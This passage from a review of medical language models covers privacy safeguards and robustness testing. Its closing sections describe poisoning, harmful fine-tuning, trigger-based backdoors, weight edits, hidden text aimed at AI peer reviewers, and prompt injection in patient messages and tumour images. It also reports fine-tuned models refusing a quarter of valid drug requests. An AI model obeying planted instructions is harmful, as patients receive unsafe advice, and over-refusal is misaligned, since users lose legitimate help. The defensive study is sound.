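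In Dadsetan and colleagues' experiment, private training widened the gap in recall between male and female patients from 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points for Meditron and from 0.0 to 3.4 for GatorTron. Its effect on ethnic gaps depended on the model. Dadsetan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of medical images and time series by Suriyakumar and colleagues. In that study, Black patients' records had the most influence on predictions for Black patients under ordinary training, but white patients' records had the most influence on those predictions under private training.

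Soleymani and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by letting the clipping limit adapt during training and replacing the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve. Accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.74, but the adaptive limit alone achieved the same accuracy. The average gap in loss (a measure of error) across sex, age and ethnicity fell by 25%, but total loss fell by 31%, so the gap did not shrink relative to overall error.

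Their results also suggest that the harm is hard to predict. Under standard private training, the gap in loss between white and non-white patients averaged 33.6 over five runs, but the two groups' average losses differed by only 7.5, so some runs must have favoured one group and some the other. A hospital would therefore have to compare the groups again each time it retrains, even if only the random seed changes. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined fairness at all.

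### Training across hospitals

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' records and sends only the changes in the model to a central server, which averages them and returns the updated model. The records stay at each hospital, so there is no central database of them to steal.

A model trained by federated learning has still learned from every record. Suppose hospital A has 300 patients and hospital B has 100. Each computes its average gradient, and the server combines them with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The result is the average gradient over all 400 patients, so the model gets the same update as it would from pooled records. In practice, hospitals usually take several training steps between exchanges, so the federated model would differ somewhat from one trained on pooled records, but nothing in the procedure discourages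 memorisation.

In federated learning, the updates that hospitals send to the server can leak too, because they are computed from patient data. Hospitals can add noise before sending their updates, which protects patients even from the server, or trust the server to add it. Mohammadi and colleagues found that federated studies often leave out the privacy parameters, which makes their protection impossible to judge. Aljohani and colleagues note that federated learning also needs a lot of computing power.

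### Substituting synthetic records

A hospital can train a generator on its real notes, have it write artificial ones, and train the final model only on those. The generator may copy real passages into its output if it was trained without privacy protection. Training it with differential privacy provides a privacy guarantee that also covers anything made from its output, including the final model.

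Differentially private synthetic text has worked badly as training data so far. In *SynBench* (2025), classifiers trained on synthetic biomedical text lost only a few points when the generator was not private, but their scores fell from about 70 to about 25 when it was, even at ε = 4. Dufour and Duncan's model trained on private synthetic notes scored about 0.22 at ε = 2, 4 and 6.

Dufour and Duncan blame the quality of the text, but their distillation result suggests the labels were also a problem. Distillation also trained the small model on synthetic notes, from a generator with only half the privacy budget, and still reached 0.33 at ε = 6. The main difference was that a second model scored the finished notes. In the plain synthetic method, the developer requests a note with certain diagnoses and uses them as its labels, even if the generator leaves one out. Anyone using synthetic notes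 should probably relabel them based on what they contain.

### Filtering what the model writes

An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it. It can look for identifiers with the kind of software that de-identifies notes, or compare the reply with the training notes and block long matches.

A search for identifiers misses the most worrying leak. If someone enters the woman's name and appointment details and asks for her history, the reply can reveal a diagnosis without containing any identifier, because the user has already supplied it. Matching replies against the training notes catches copied passages but not paraphrases. It also requires a searchable copy of those notes alongside the live system, and that copy has to be protected too. A strict filter would also block a lot of harmless boilerplate. Of the memorised passages that Ronaghi and colleagues found, 4.9% appeared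 in the notes of more than 8,000 patients, so a sensible filter would ignore text that many patients' notes share.

No filter helps once someone has a copy of the weights, because they can run the model without it.

### Removing a patient after training

Deleting a patient's notes at her request does not remove what a model has learned from them. The reliable solution is to retrain the model without her notes, but Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning Imperative* that this can take weeks and cost millions of dollars for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights to remove the influence of chosen records, known as the forget set, while keeping the model's other abilities.

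Testers check the result in several ways:

- They measure accuracy on the forget set, which should fall to about the level of a model that never saw those records.
- They compare the model's output with the original text. A close match means that unlearning failed, but a poor match proves little, because the model may still give the same facts in other words.
- They run a membership inference attack on the forgotten records.
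- They compute a truth ratio, which measures how strongly the model prefers true answers to false ones, and compare its distribution with that of a model trained without the forget set. This works only in experiments where that second model exists. The usual benchmark, TOFU, uses invented facts.
- They test the remaining records and general tasks, since a model that has forgotten everything would pass the other tests.

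Unlearning may suppress memorized text without erasing it, so an unusual prompt or further training on similar text can bring it back. Kang and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet solved robust, verifiable unlearning. Near-copies of notes make unlearning harder in hospitals. If the forget set (the records to be unlearned) contains one of a patient's notes but misses an edited version in another file, the model still has a source for the same facts. Testers should therefore try paraphrased questions and repeat their tests after any later fine-tuning.

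A hospital can often avoid the problem by planning for retraining. Dufour and Duncan's ordinary LoRA model took about 3 hours to train on one graphics card. If patient data has affected only the small set of weights that LoRA adds, the hospital can discard those weights, remove the patient's records from the training set and retrain overnight.

### Matching the remedy to the threat

| Threat | Most useful remedy | What remains |
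|---|---|---|
| The model repeats passages from notes | Removing near-copies, limiting passes, filtering outputs | Paraphrases and some passages that appear only once |
| Someone uses a name and appointment details to get a diagnosis | De-identifying notes before training | Patients whose history identifies them |
| Someone tests whether a patient was in the training data | Differential privacy with a small ε per patient | Lower accuracy, possibly more so for small groups |
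| Another hospital or a central server sees raw records | Federated learning | Leaks from the updates and the finished model |
| Someone obtains the weights | De-identification and differential privacy | Whatever the chosen ε allows |
| A patient asks for erasure | Retraining without her records | Copies of the old model already in use elsewhere |

The choice of protections depends mostly on who will have the model. If a hospital keeps the model on its own machines for a few dozen staff, it may be enough to de-identify the notes, carefully remove near-copies and log every query. If the hospital plans to publish the weights, it needs differential privacy with a small ε, because it cannot restrict queries or recall the model later. If a model trained this way is too inaccurate to be useful, the hospital should not publish a model trained on those records.

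## Testing answers against ordinary changes in wording and false premises

A language model may change its advice because a patient mistyped a word, used a brand name or sounded upset. It may also accept a false statement in a question and base its answer on it. Both faults can occur without an attacker. A hospital can test for them with a few hundred cases, without access to the model's weights.

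### Separating the effect of wording from chance

The tester starts with cases that the model answers correctly, changes something that should not matter, and counts how many answers change. The count needs a control, because most models have some randomness and can give two different answers to the same prompt. The tester therefore also repeats each case unchanged, and subtracts:

excess change = share of answers changed after the alteration − share changed on plain repetition

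Suppose a model answers 200 cases correctly. If the tester then repeats the cases word for word, 12 answers change (6%), and if the tester rewords them, 26 change (13%). Rewording then accounts for about 7 of the 13 percentage points. The word-for-word repeat also corrects for luck, since some of the first answers were right by chance and would have been wrong on a second attempt whatever the wording.

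Each version of a question should go into a fresh conversation, because a model may repeat an earlier answer that is still in its context and so appear more consistent than it is. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) compares medical allocation decisions that models made with and without their previous answer in context, and finds that including it affects their behaviour.

Average accuracy does not show whether a model answers consistently when the wording changes. Suppose a model scores 85% on each of five wordings of the same 100 cases, giving 15 wrong answers per wording and 75 in total. If the same 15 cases fail every time, the model gets 85 cases right under all five wordings. If the 75 errors fall on 75 different cases, it gets only 25 right under all five. If the errors are independent, it gets about 44 right (100 × 0.85⁵). The average is 85% in all three situations, so a tester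 should also report the share of cases that the model gets right under every wording.

*Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) describes two common measures of robustness: the fall in accuracy between original and altered questions, and the variation in a model's answers to questions with the same meaning. Accuracy can stay the same even when the answers vary widely, because rewording may correct as many answers as it spoils.

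### Swapping drug names

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic drug names with brand names in 726 exam questions. Of these, 378 came from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical exams. Accuracy fell by an average of about 4 percentage points across 23 models. Llama 3 70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. GPT-4o fell from 90.4% to 87.4%, a net loss of about 21 questions. One model, Gemini 1 Pro, improved by 4 points.

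In a separate multiple-choice test, the larger models matched brand names to generic names with over 97% accuracy, so failure to recognize the names does not explain the drop. The models did not reliably apply these matches when the question was about something else.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised the exam questions. They found overlaps with 99% of MedQA's test questions in Dolma, a large public training set, but with only 34% of MedMCQA's. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, the set with less overlap. They also tested a model trained only on Dolma, and its accuracy fell by 3 points on MedMCQA but not at all on MedQA. However, its original MedQA score was 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so there was little room for it to fall.

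The results for fine-tuned models point more clearly to memorisation. Two medical versions of Llama 3 8B scored 80% and 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the base model, but lost 14 and 15 points after the swap, twice as much as the base model. Both still scored higher than the base model on the altered questions, so fine-tuning had helped, but less than the original scores suggested.

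Some scores for commercial models look doubtful. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97% on the original questions, higher than the much stronger GPT-4o, which suggests that at least some of these models were run or scored incorrectly.

A model can also get an answer from the form of a drug's name. The ending "-olol" in metoprolol marks a beta blocker, but that clue disappears if a question uses the brand name Lopressor instead. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports on a study of Olmo 3, an open model whose training data anyone can search. The model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51% to 59% of the drugs tested, and its answers seemed to depend on such word parts for another 12% to 18%.

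### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) measured how much answers changed beyond the variation that comes from repeating the same question. They altered each of 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit in nine ways. Two changes concerned the patient's gender. A program made five others by adding typing errors, exclamation marks or extra spaces, or by putting all the text in capitals or lower case. For the last two, Llama 3 8B rewrote the message in hesitant or dramatic language.

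Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) answered each version three times. Llama 3 8B then labeled each answer for, among other things, whether it told the patient to manage at home. The table shows changes in that advice, in percentage points above those seen when the same text was simply repeated. The last column uses doctors' answers to some of the cases as the standard.

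| Alteration | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The figures for capitals and lower case are the most convincing, because changing the case leaves every word intact. Dramatic language had the largest effect, but a small model wrote those versions and may have made some symptoms sound worse or milder, although Gourabathina and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand. Advice on whether to see a clinician changed less, by about 1 to 5 points.

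They also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style and skin cases, both as written summaries and as simulated conversations. Every alteration reduced accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Oddly, changes to capitals or spacing and typing errors all had about the same effect, so part of the loss may come from something else the altered runs had in common. Running unaltered cases through the same software would show whether it does.

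Other evidence suggests that typing errors matter less. In *BioPulse-QA* (2026), typing errors left the F1 scores of all four models unchanged on questions about drug labels. Paraphrasing questions about clinical trials raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.43 to 0.50 and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.57 to 0.49. Individual answers could have changed more than these overall scores show. The tasks also differ, since a drug label usually gives a definite answer, whereas deciding whether a tired cancer patient can stay at home is often a close call, and a small change in the prompt can change the answer.

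### Removing the expected answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. Six models answered both versions with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Correct on original, of 68 | Correct on altered, of 68 |
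|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

Like Pan and colleagues' adaptive tests, this alteration creates a new right choice, so it does not strictly test robustness. Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical reasoning has not changed, and that a model that had worked out the answer would notice it was missing. That is reasonable, but a model may also avoid "none of the other answers" because it is rarely correct in exams. Asking the same questions without options would help distinguish failed reasoning from avoidance of that choice. If a model names the right treatment without options but then fails to choose "none", its weakness is more in handling exam options than in medicine.

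The same problem occurs in practice. If a doctor asks whether a breathless patient has asthma, pneumonia or bronchitis, but the patient has heart failure, the model needs to reject all three.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy. Later reasoning models may do better still, but scores on unaltered exams cannot confirm it. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 all scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on unaltered Japanese licensing questions. But o3-mini had also scored 96% on Bedi and colleagues' original questions, then lost 11 of its 65 correct answers when the questions were altered.

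### When the answer ought to change

Some wording changes that look harmless alter the clinical meaning of a question. When Gallifant and colleagues first swapped drug names automatically, the program replaced intravenous drugs with brands of skin cream, and one ingredient of a combination antibiotic with a brand name. It also treated insulin as a drug name where the question meant the body's own hormone. Two physicians reviewed the questions and removed such cases.

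A subtler version of this problem could arise for the woman with heart failure. If someone changes "metoprolol" in her summary to "Lopressor", the text now specifies a short-acting form, but the long-acting form, Toprol-XL, is the one with good evidence in heart failure. A model that then suggests reviewing the prescription has responded correctly, and a tester would be wrong to count the new answer as a failure.

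Tone can be informative too. "I think my stool may have been black" is weaker evidence of bleeding than "my stool was black", and sudden distress or garbled typing can be a symptom. The choice of drug name also suggests who is asking, and models vary the name in their answers depending on the reader. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that when models mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, they used the brand name Zoloft in 35.3% of answers to patients and 16.5% of answers to clinicians. Models can appropriately use simpler language for patients, but they should not change the dose or leave out a warning.

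Clinicians should therefore judge whether each pair of prompts calls for the same advice before they see the model's answers. Otherwise they may excuse a change because the new answer sounds sensible. This review takes time and reduces the number of usable cases. Bedi and colleagues lost 32 of their 100 questions this way.

### Invented details and false premises

Sometimes the correct response is to challenge a false premise in the question. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave six models 300 simulated clinical notes with invented details, such as a nonexistent lab test or disease. According to eMarketer's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*, the models returned false information in 50% to 82% of cases. They often went beyond repeating the invented details. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* describes them confidently explaining conditions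 that do not exist.

A test that uses invented diseases also needs real but obscure ones as a control. A model that labeled every unfamiliar disease fictitious would get a perfect score on the invented ones, but it would be dangerous for patients with rare conditions.

Omar and colleagues published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, covering 20 models and over 3.4 million runs. According to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, the material included real discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted. This is closer to hospital use, where an error copied from an old note looks like the text around it. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that the models' safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language.

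How often a model accepts an invented term does not show how much harm would follow. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist. Errors serious enough to affect treatment appeared in 26.7% of answers to those questions and 1.8% of the rest. With one answer per model and question, that is 60 of 225 answers against 5 of 275. Questions with invented terms therefore account for nearly all of the serious errors, and a test that used only valid questions would have made these models look safe.

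Models can go along with a false premise even when they can produce the fact that contradicts it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose 50 drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly. They asked each model for a persuasive letter warning that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead, although the two are the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter all 50 times, and Llama 3 8B wrote it 47 times. Llama 3 70B refused most often, in 21 cases.

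The premise is somewhat plausible even though the two products share an active ingredient, because a manufacturer can contaminate a batch and regulators do recall single products. A model might therefore do better to request evidence for the warning before refusing. But writing the letter as asked would require the model to invent side effects, and the premise's plausibility does not excuse that.

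### What the remedies achieve and cost

Changing the instructions is the easiest remedy. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32, but the two Llama models hardly changed. When the prompt also told the models to recall how the two drugs were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests and gave the right reason. Llama 3 70B rejected 46 and GPT-4o-mini rejected 31. Llama 3 8B also refused far more often, but in 33 cases it gave no correct reason, which leaves the user with the same false belief.

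The reminder worked partly because the researchers knew which fact mattered. They acknowledge that nobody can write such a hint in advance for every mistaken question. A general warning helps less. When Omar and colleagues told the models that some information might be inaccurate, the average error rate fell from 66% to 44%.

Fine-tuning made refusal more reliable. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good answers that larger models had given when they received both hints. They then tested the two models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples. GPT-4o-mini refused all 100, up from 12 before fine-tuning, and gave the correct reason in 79. Llama 3 8B refused 99, up from 30, and gave the correct reason in 70. Both models also became more likely to refuse requests about writers and their pseudonyms, so they had learned more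 than a list of drugs.

After fine-tuning, the models also refused some valid requests. Of 20 such requests, half based on real drug safety recalls, GPT-4o-mini carried out 15 and Llama 3 8B carried out 12. A tool that refuses a quarter or more of valid requests would be a poor choice for a pharmacy, even allowing for the small sample, though Chen and colleagues call the result a successful balance and note that the models explained their refusals. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

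Developers can also train a model on the same question written with misspellings, synonyms and lay terms. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Moradi and Samwald made biomedical models more robust by adding text with altered characters and words to the training data. Each variant must keep the same correct answer, so clinicians have more to review. A hospital's software could also add the generic name beside each brand name in the prompt. It should keep the brand name because automatic matches can be wrong. Gallifant and colleagues had to cut 2,271 automatically matched generic drugs to 525 reliable pairs.

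Sampling several answers and taking the majority removes some of the randomness. If a model is right 80% of the time on a question and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be right 94% of the time. At 40%, however, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, so this method lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. Five answers also cost five times as much as one. Repeating the same wording doesn't reduce sensitivity to wording, so the samples should use different versions of the question.

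Retrieval gives the model sources to check a claim against. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites the MedROAD V2 system, in which mandatory web search checks cut hallucinations from about 10% to 3% but made answers take three to five times as long. Those rates cover all generated clinical content, and the effect on false premises may differ. A search for an invented disease should find nothing, but this helps only if the software treats an empty result as a warning. Otherwise the model may receive passages about a real disease with a similar name and use them to describe the invented one.

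Abstaining means the model gives no answer when it is unsure and passes the question to a person. One rule is to answer only when all five wordings lead to the same advice. For the model that scores 85% on each wording, with independent errors, this would stop almost every wrong answer, but it would also send about 56% of questions to a clinician. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer to the same 15 cases under every wording, the rule would catch none of them. A hospital can run the five wordings on its own cases to see which situation it is closer to before it decides how many clinicians the service needs.

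## Defending against poisoned data, altered models and hidden instructions

Users sometimes change a model's answer by accident, but attackers do it deliberately, often out of the user's sight, by tampering with the model's training text, its weights or the documents it reads. All three kinds of attack have worked in experiments, but they required very different kinds of access. One required only a web page, while another required malicious software in the patient's browser.

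### Who could attack, and through what

Suppose again that a doctor asks a model about the discharge summary of the woman with heart failure. The answer depends on material that many people could have altered.

| What the attacker changes | Who can reach it | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Public text that developers collect for training | Anyone who can publish a web page or preprint | Belief in a false claim, or demand for a product |
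| Fine-tuning examples | Staff, contractors and data suppliers | Slanted advice on a chosen subject |
| The weights of an open model | Anyone who shares a modified copy | Slanted advice wherever someone installs the copy |
| Instructions that an app adds to each question | The company that built the app, or an intruder in its systems | Sales of a drug or test |
| Notes, web pages and images that the model reads | Outside clinics, website owners and anyone else whose files enter the record | A false diagnosis, private data or an unauthorised action |
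| The user's message | Malicious software on the user's device | Unsafe advice to that user |

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, suggest that drug companies and health care providers could use these attacks to serve their own interests. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, add blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors to the list of possible attackers. Neither group estimates how likely an attack is. A hospital can more easily judge how an attacker could get access than why someone would attack. It can decide where it gets its models, who may edit its fine-tuning data and what its software lets a model read, though it can't control what strangers publish.

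### False text in the training data

Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in the data a model learns from. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated such an attack by adding false, AI-written medical articles to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. A real attacker would put the articles online for developers' web crawlers to collect. NYU Langone, where the team works, gives the example of an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

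As Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data raised harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change. (The 4.8% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, which would be a larger effect.)

The amount of false text needed to make up 0.001% of a training set grows with the size of the set. For a model trained on 30 billion tokens, it is 300,000 tokens, or 200 articles of 1,500 tokens each. For LLaMA 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, it is 100,000 such articles. Attacking a very large model would be much harder if the harm depends on the share of false text, but not if it depends on the number of false articles.

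Developers can reduce the risk by choosing their sources carefully. According to Artsi and colleagues, about 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to prefer human-moderated text and to document where each dataset came from and how they filtered it. A hospital that buys a finished model can ask for this documentation, but usually can't inspect the text itself.

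Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, such as a "treats" link between metformin and type 2 diabetes. Their program flags medical claims in an answer that the graph does not support. It works with any model, and NYU Langone reports that it runs in near-real time on consumer hardware. In their test, it flagged 91.9% of harmful outputs (recall), and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful (precision).

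Precision would probably be much lower in a clinic, where harmful answers are rarer than in a test of poisoned models. Consider a screen with 92% recall that also flags 10% of harmless passages. Out of 10,000 passages, of which 1 in 100 is harmful:

- the screen flags 92 of the 100 harmful passages and misses 8;
- it also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones;
- so only 92 of its 1,082 flags, or 8.5%, are correct.

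The result could be worse. If half the outputs in Alber and colleagues' test were harmful, the published recall and precision imply a false-alarm rate of about 21%. At that rate, if 1 passage in 100 were harmful, only about 4% of flagged passages would be harmful.

Clinicians would soon learn to ignore a warning that is wrong more than nine times in ten. A second check, applied only to flagged passages, would raise the share of correct flags from 8.5% to 46% if it had the same error rates as the 92% screen and its errors were independent. But the two checks together would miss 15 of the 100 harmful passages instead of 8. Neither check would catch an answer that states only true facts but leaves out a vital warning, and both might flag a new treatment that the graph does not yet contain.

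### Models altered by fine-tuning or editing

Fine-tuning gives an attacker much more control than a few false web pages do. Yang and colleagues tried to make models advise against COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe a dangerous pair of drugs and order unnecessary scans. They used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. In one attack, they added an instruction to the part of the prompt that the app supplies and the user does not see. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, after which an ordinary prompt was enough to produce such answers. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation.

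| Recommendation | Model | Unaltered | Hidden instruction | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | GPT-4o | 88.1% | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| Vaccine | Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5% | 2.5% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug pair | GPT-4o | 1.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
| Dangerous drug pair | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | GPT-4o | 29.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| MRI scan | Llama 3.3 70B | 36.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

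To add the hidden instruction, an attacker must run the app or have broken into it. Developers build models to obey the app's operator, so these results largely reflect normal obedience. The medical model PMC-LLaMA 13B resisted better than the others, and its rate for the dangerous drug pair rose only from 2.5% to 11.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor understanding of instructions in general. They advise making all prompts visible to users. This would expose a dishonest app more reliably than any test of the underlying model.

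The fine-tuning attack requires someone to train the model and pass the altered version on. It also required a lot of harmful data. The attack worked better as the harmful share of the training examples grew, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at around 75%. An attack can need far less harmful data if it uses a trigger, a phrase known to the attacker that switches the harmful behaviour on. Researchers call a model with a hidden trigger backdoored. Goh and colleagues cite work by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's output when the trigger appeared. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the phrase, so a backdoored model would pass them.

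Yang and colleagues' attack was hard to detect from exam scores, even though it used no trigger. GPT-4o scored 80.2% on MedQA after fine-tuning on harmful drug advice and 80.8% after fine-tuning on harmless drug advice. The gap was wider on PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from medical literature, where the harmful version scored 61.2% and the harmless one 67.7%. But a third version, fine-tuned on harmless advice about medical tests, scored only 61.6%, so a hospital with a single copy of the model would have no reason to find 61.2% suspicious.

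The malicious answers were also hard to recognise, because the models justified them plausibly. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so this figure probably means GPT-4 accepted almost every malicious answer.

They did find a trace in the weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B using LoRA, the method that trains a small set of added weights, on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% harmful. For the vectors w that make up the added weights, they computed

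‖w‖∞ = max |wᵢ|

which is the largest absolute value in the vector. These maxima tended to be larger in models trained on more harmful data. A likely reason is that a model has to change more to give answers it would normally avoid.

Unusually large weights are a promising clue but not yet a usable test. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can identify them without a clean model to compare against. Legitimate fine-tuning can also change a model a great deal. After training on harmless answers, Llama 2 70B recommended the vaccine for 87% of patients, up from 8%. The smallest share of harmful training examples in the comparison was 50%, so an attack that used a trigger and a few hundred examples might affect the weights much less.

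An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han and colleagues planted false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, and tested the edits with 1,025 examples. The model repeated the false facts but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Someone could upload such a model to a public site, where it would look like any other copy.

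Further training by the hospital may not remove a backdoor from an altered model. Goh and colleagues cite research from Anthropic in which backdoors survived three standard kinds of safety training. It is safer to download a model from its original developer and compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer computed the hash, but the developer's own training data may still have been poisoned.

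### Fabricated papers and conclusions mined from the literature

Researchers use software to extract links between drugs, genes and diseases from millions of abstracts, and to rank drugs by their likely relevance to a given disease. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a fabricated paper could distort these rankings. They built a knowledge graph from 3,818,528 papers, then added one abstract written by language models to promote a chosen drug. This moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tested from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

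The attacker only needs to be able to publish where the graph's builders collect papers, and doesn't need access to the graph itself. Graphs built from preprints were easier to distort than graphs of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. Rare and new drugs were also more vulnerable, probably because they have fewer genuine links to outweigh a false one. Larger graphs with more kinds of information were more resistant.

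At its strictest setting, a program that removed suspicious links weakened the attack, but it also discarded many real links, which made the graph less useful. When GPT-4 screened the papers, 78.2% of the fabricated ones passed even a strict version of its check.

A high ranking is only a suggestion, and a scientist would normally read the supporting papers before starting an experiment. The more likely harm is wasted laboratory work. A research group could guard against this by recalculating the ranking with each supporting paper left out in turn. If a drug drops from the top ten to the top 1,000 when one abstract is removed, someone should read that abstract closely. The knowledge-graph check on a model's answers could have the same weakness. If software builds the graph from the literature without review, an attacker could plant both a false claim and the link that makes it look true.

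Models that retrieve documents to answer questions face a similar risk. *KEPo* (2026) tested attacks on systems that organise retrieved text as a graph, including one that used a medical collection. Planted text misled the models even when genuine text contradicted it.

An author can easily attack peer review by using text that human readers cannot see to instruct an AI model to praise the paper. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (2026) reports that reviewers increasingly give manuscripts to commercial models, although journals prohibit it. An editor can expose hidden text by converting the file to plain text and comparing it with the visible page.

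### Instructions hidden in messages and images

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested planted instructions in 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Half were controls. In the other 108, a program altered the patient's side of the conversation at the third of six turns, and the researchers checked whether the model's main recommendation, at the fourth turn, was unsafe. The planted text contained either an argument adapted to the patient's condition or invented evidence.

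The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made it in all of their attacked conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku made it in 30 of 36. The unsafe advice persisted to the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, in 69.4% of all attacked conversations and 38.9% of those with Claude 3 Haiku.

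The 12 scenarios ranged from red ginseng for high blood pressure to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Severity made little difference to the success rate. The article reports success in 33 of 36 conversations for the scenarios it rates as extremely harmful, but it lists five such scenarios, which makes 45 conversations. The refusals it describes imply 42 successes, or 93%.

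Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of October 2025, this time altering the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None recommended it in the controls. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, which would still be alarming for this drug.

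This second experiment assumed that the attacker had much more access than is needed to plant a web page. Malicious code in the patient's browser intercepted that first message and added hidden instructions before the model received it. That code could probably also rewrite the model's reply on the screen, and then even a perfectly robust model would not protect the patient. The best defence against this attack is to keep malicious extensions out of the browser. The results matter more for systems that read outside documents, because an attacker can plant text in those documents without controlling anyone's computer. But Lee and colleagues did not test that route, and a model may be less likely to follow instructions in a document than in a user's message.

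Clusmann and colleagues tested four models by planting instructions to overlook the tumour alongside images of confirmed cancers. They made 594 attacks using 18 images, which included scans, endoscopy pictures, microscope slides and photographs of skin. The table shows how often each model missed the tumour.

| Model | Original image | With planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
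| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

One method put the instruction in the prompt as ordinary text, while the others wrote it in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. The writing was clear in some images, and tiny or nearly the colour of the background in others. Hard-to-see writing worked about as well as clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast made the attack much weaker on the two Claude models. Since every image showed a cancer, the experiment did not test whether an instruction could make a model report a tumour in a healthy patient.

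An attacker would have to alter the image or the prompt before it reached the model, for example at an outside imaging centre that sends its scans on a disc, or through a malicious browser extension. A radiologist looking at the same scan would still see the tumour, because the attack does not change that part of the image. The danger is greatest where the model's report determines which scans a radiologist reads first, or whether anyone reads them at all.

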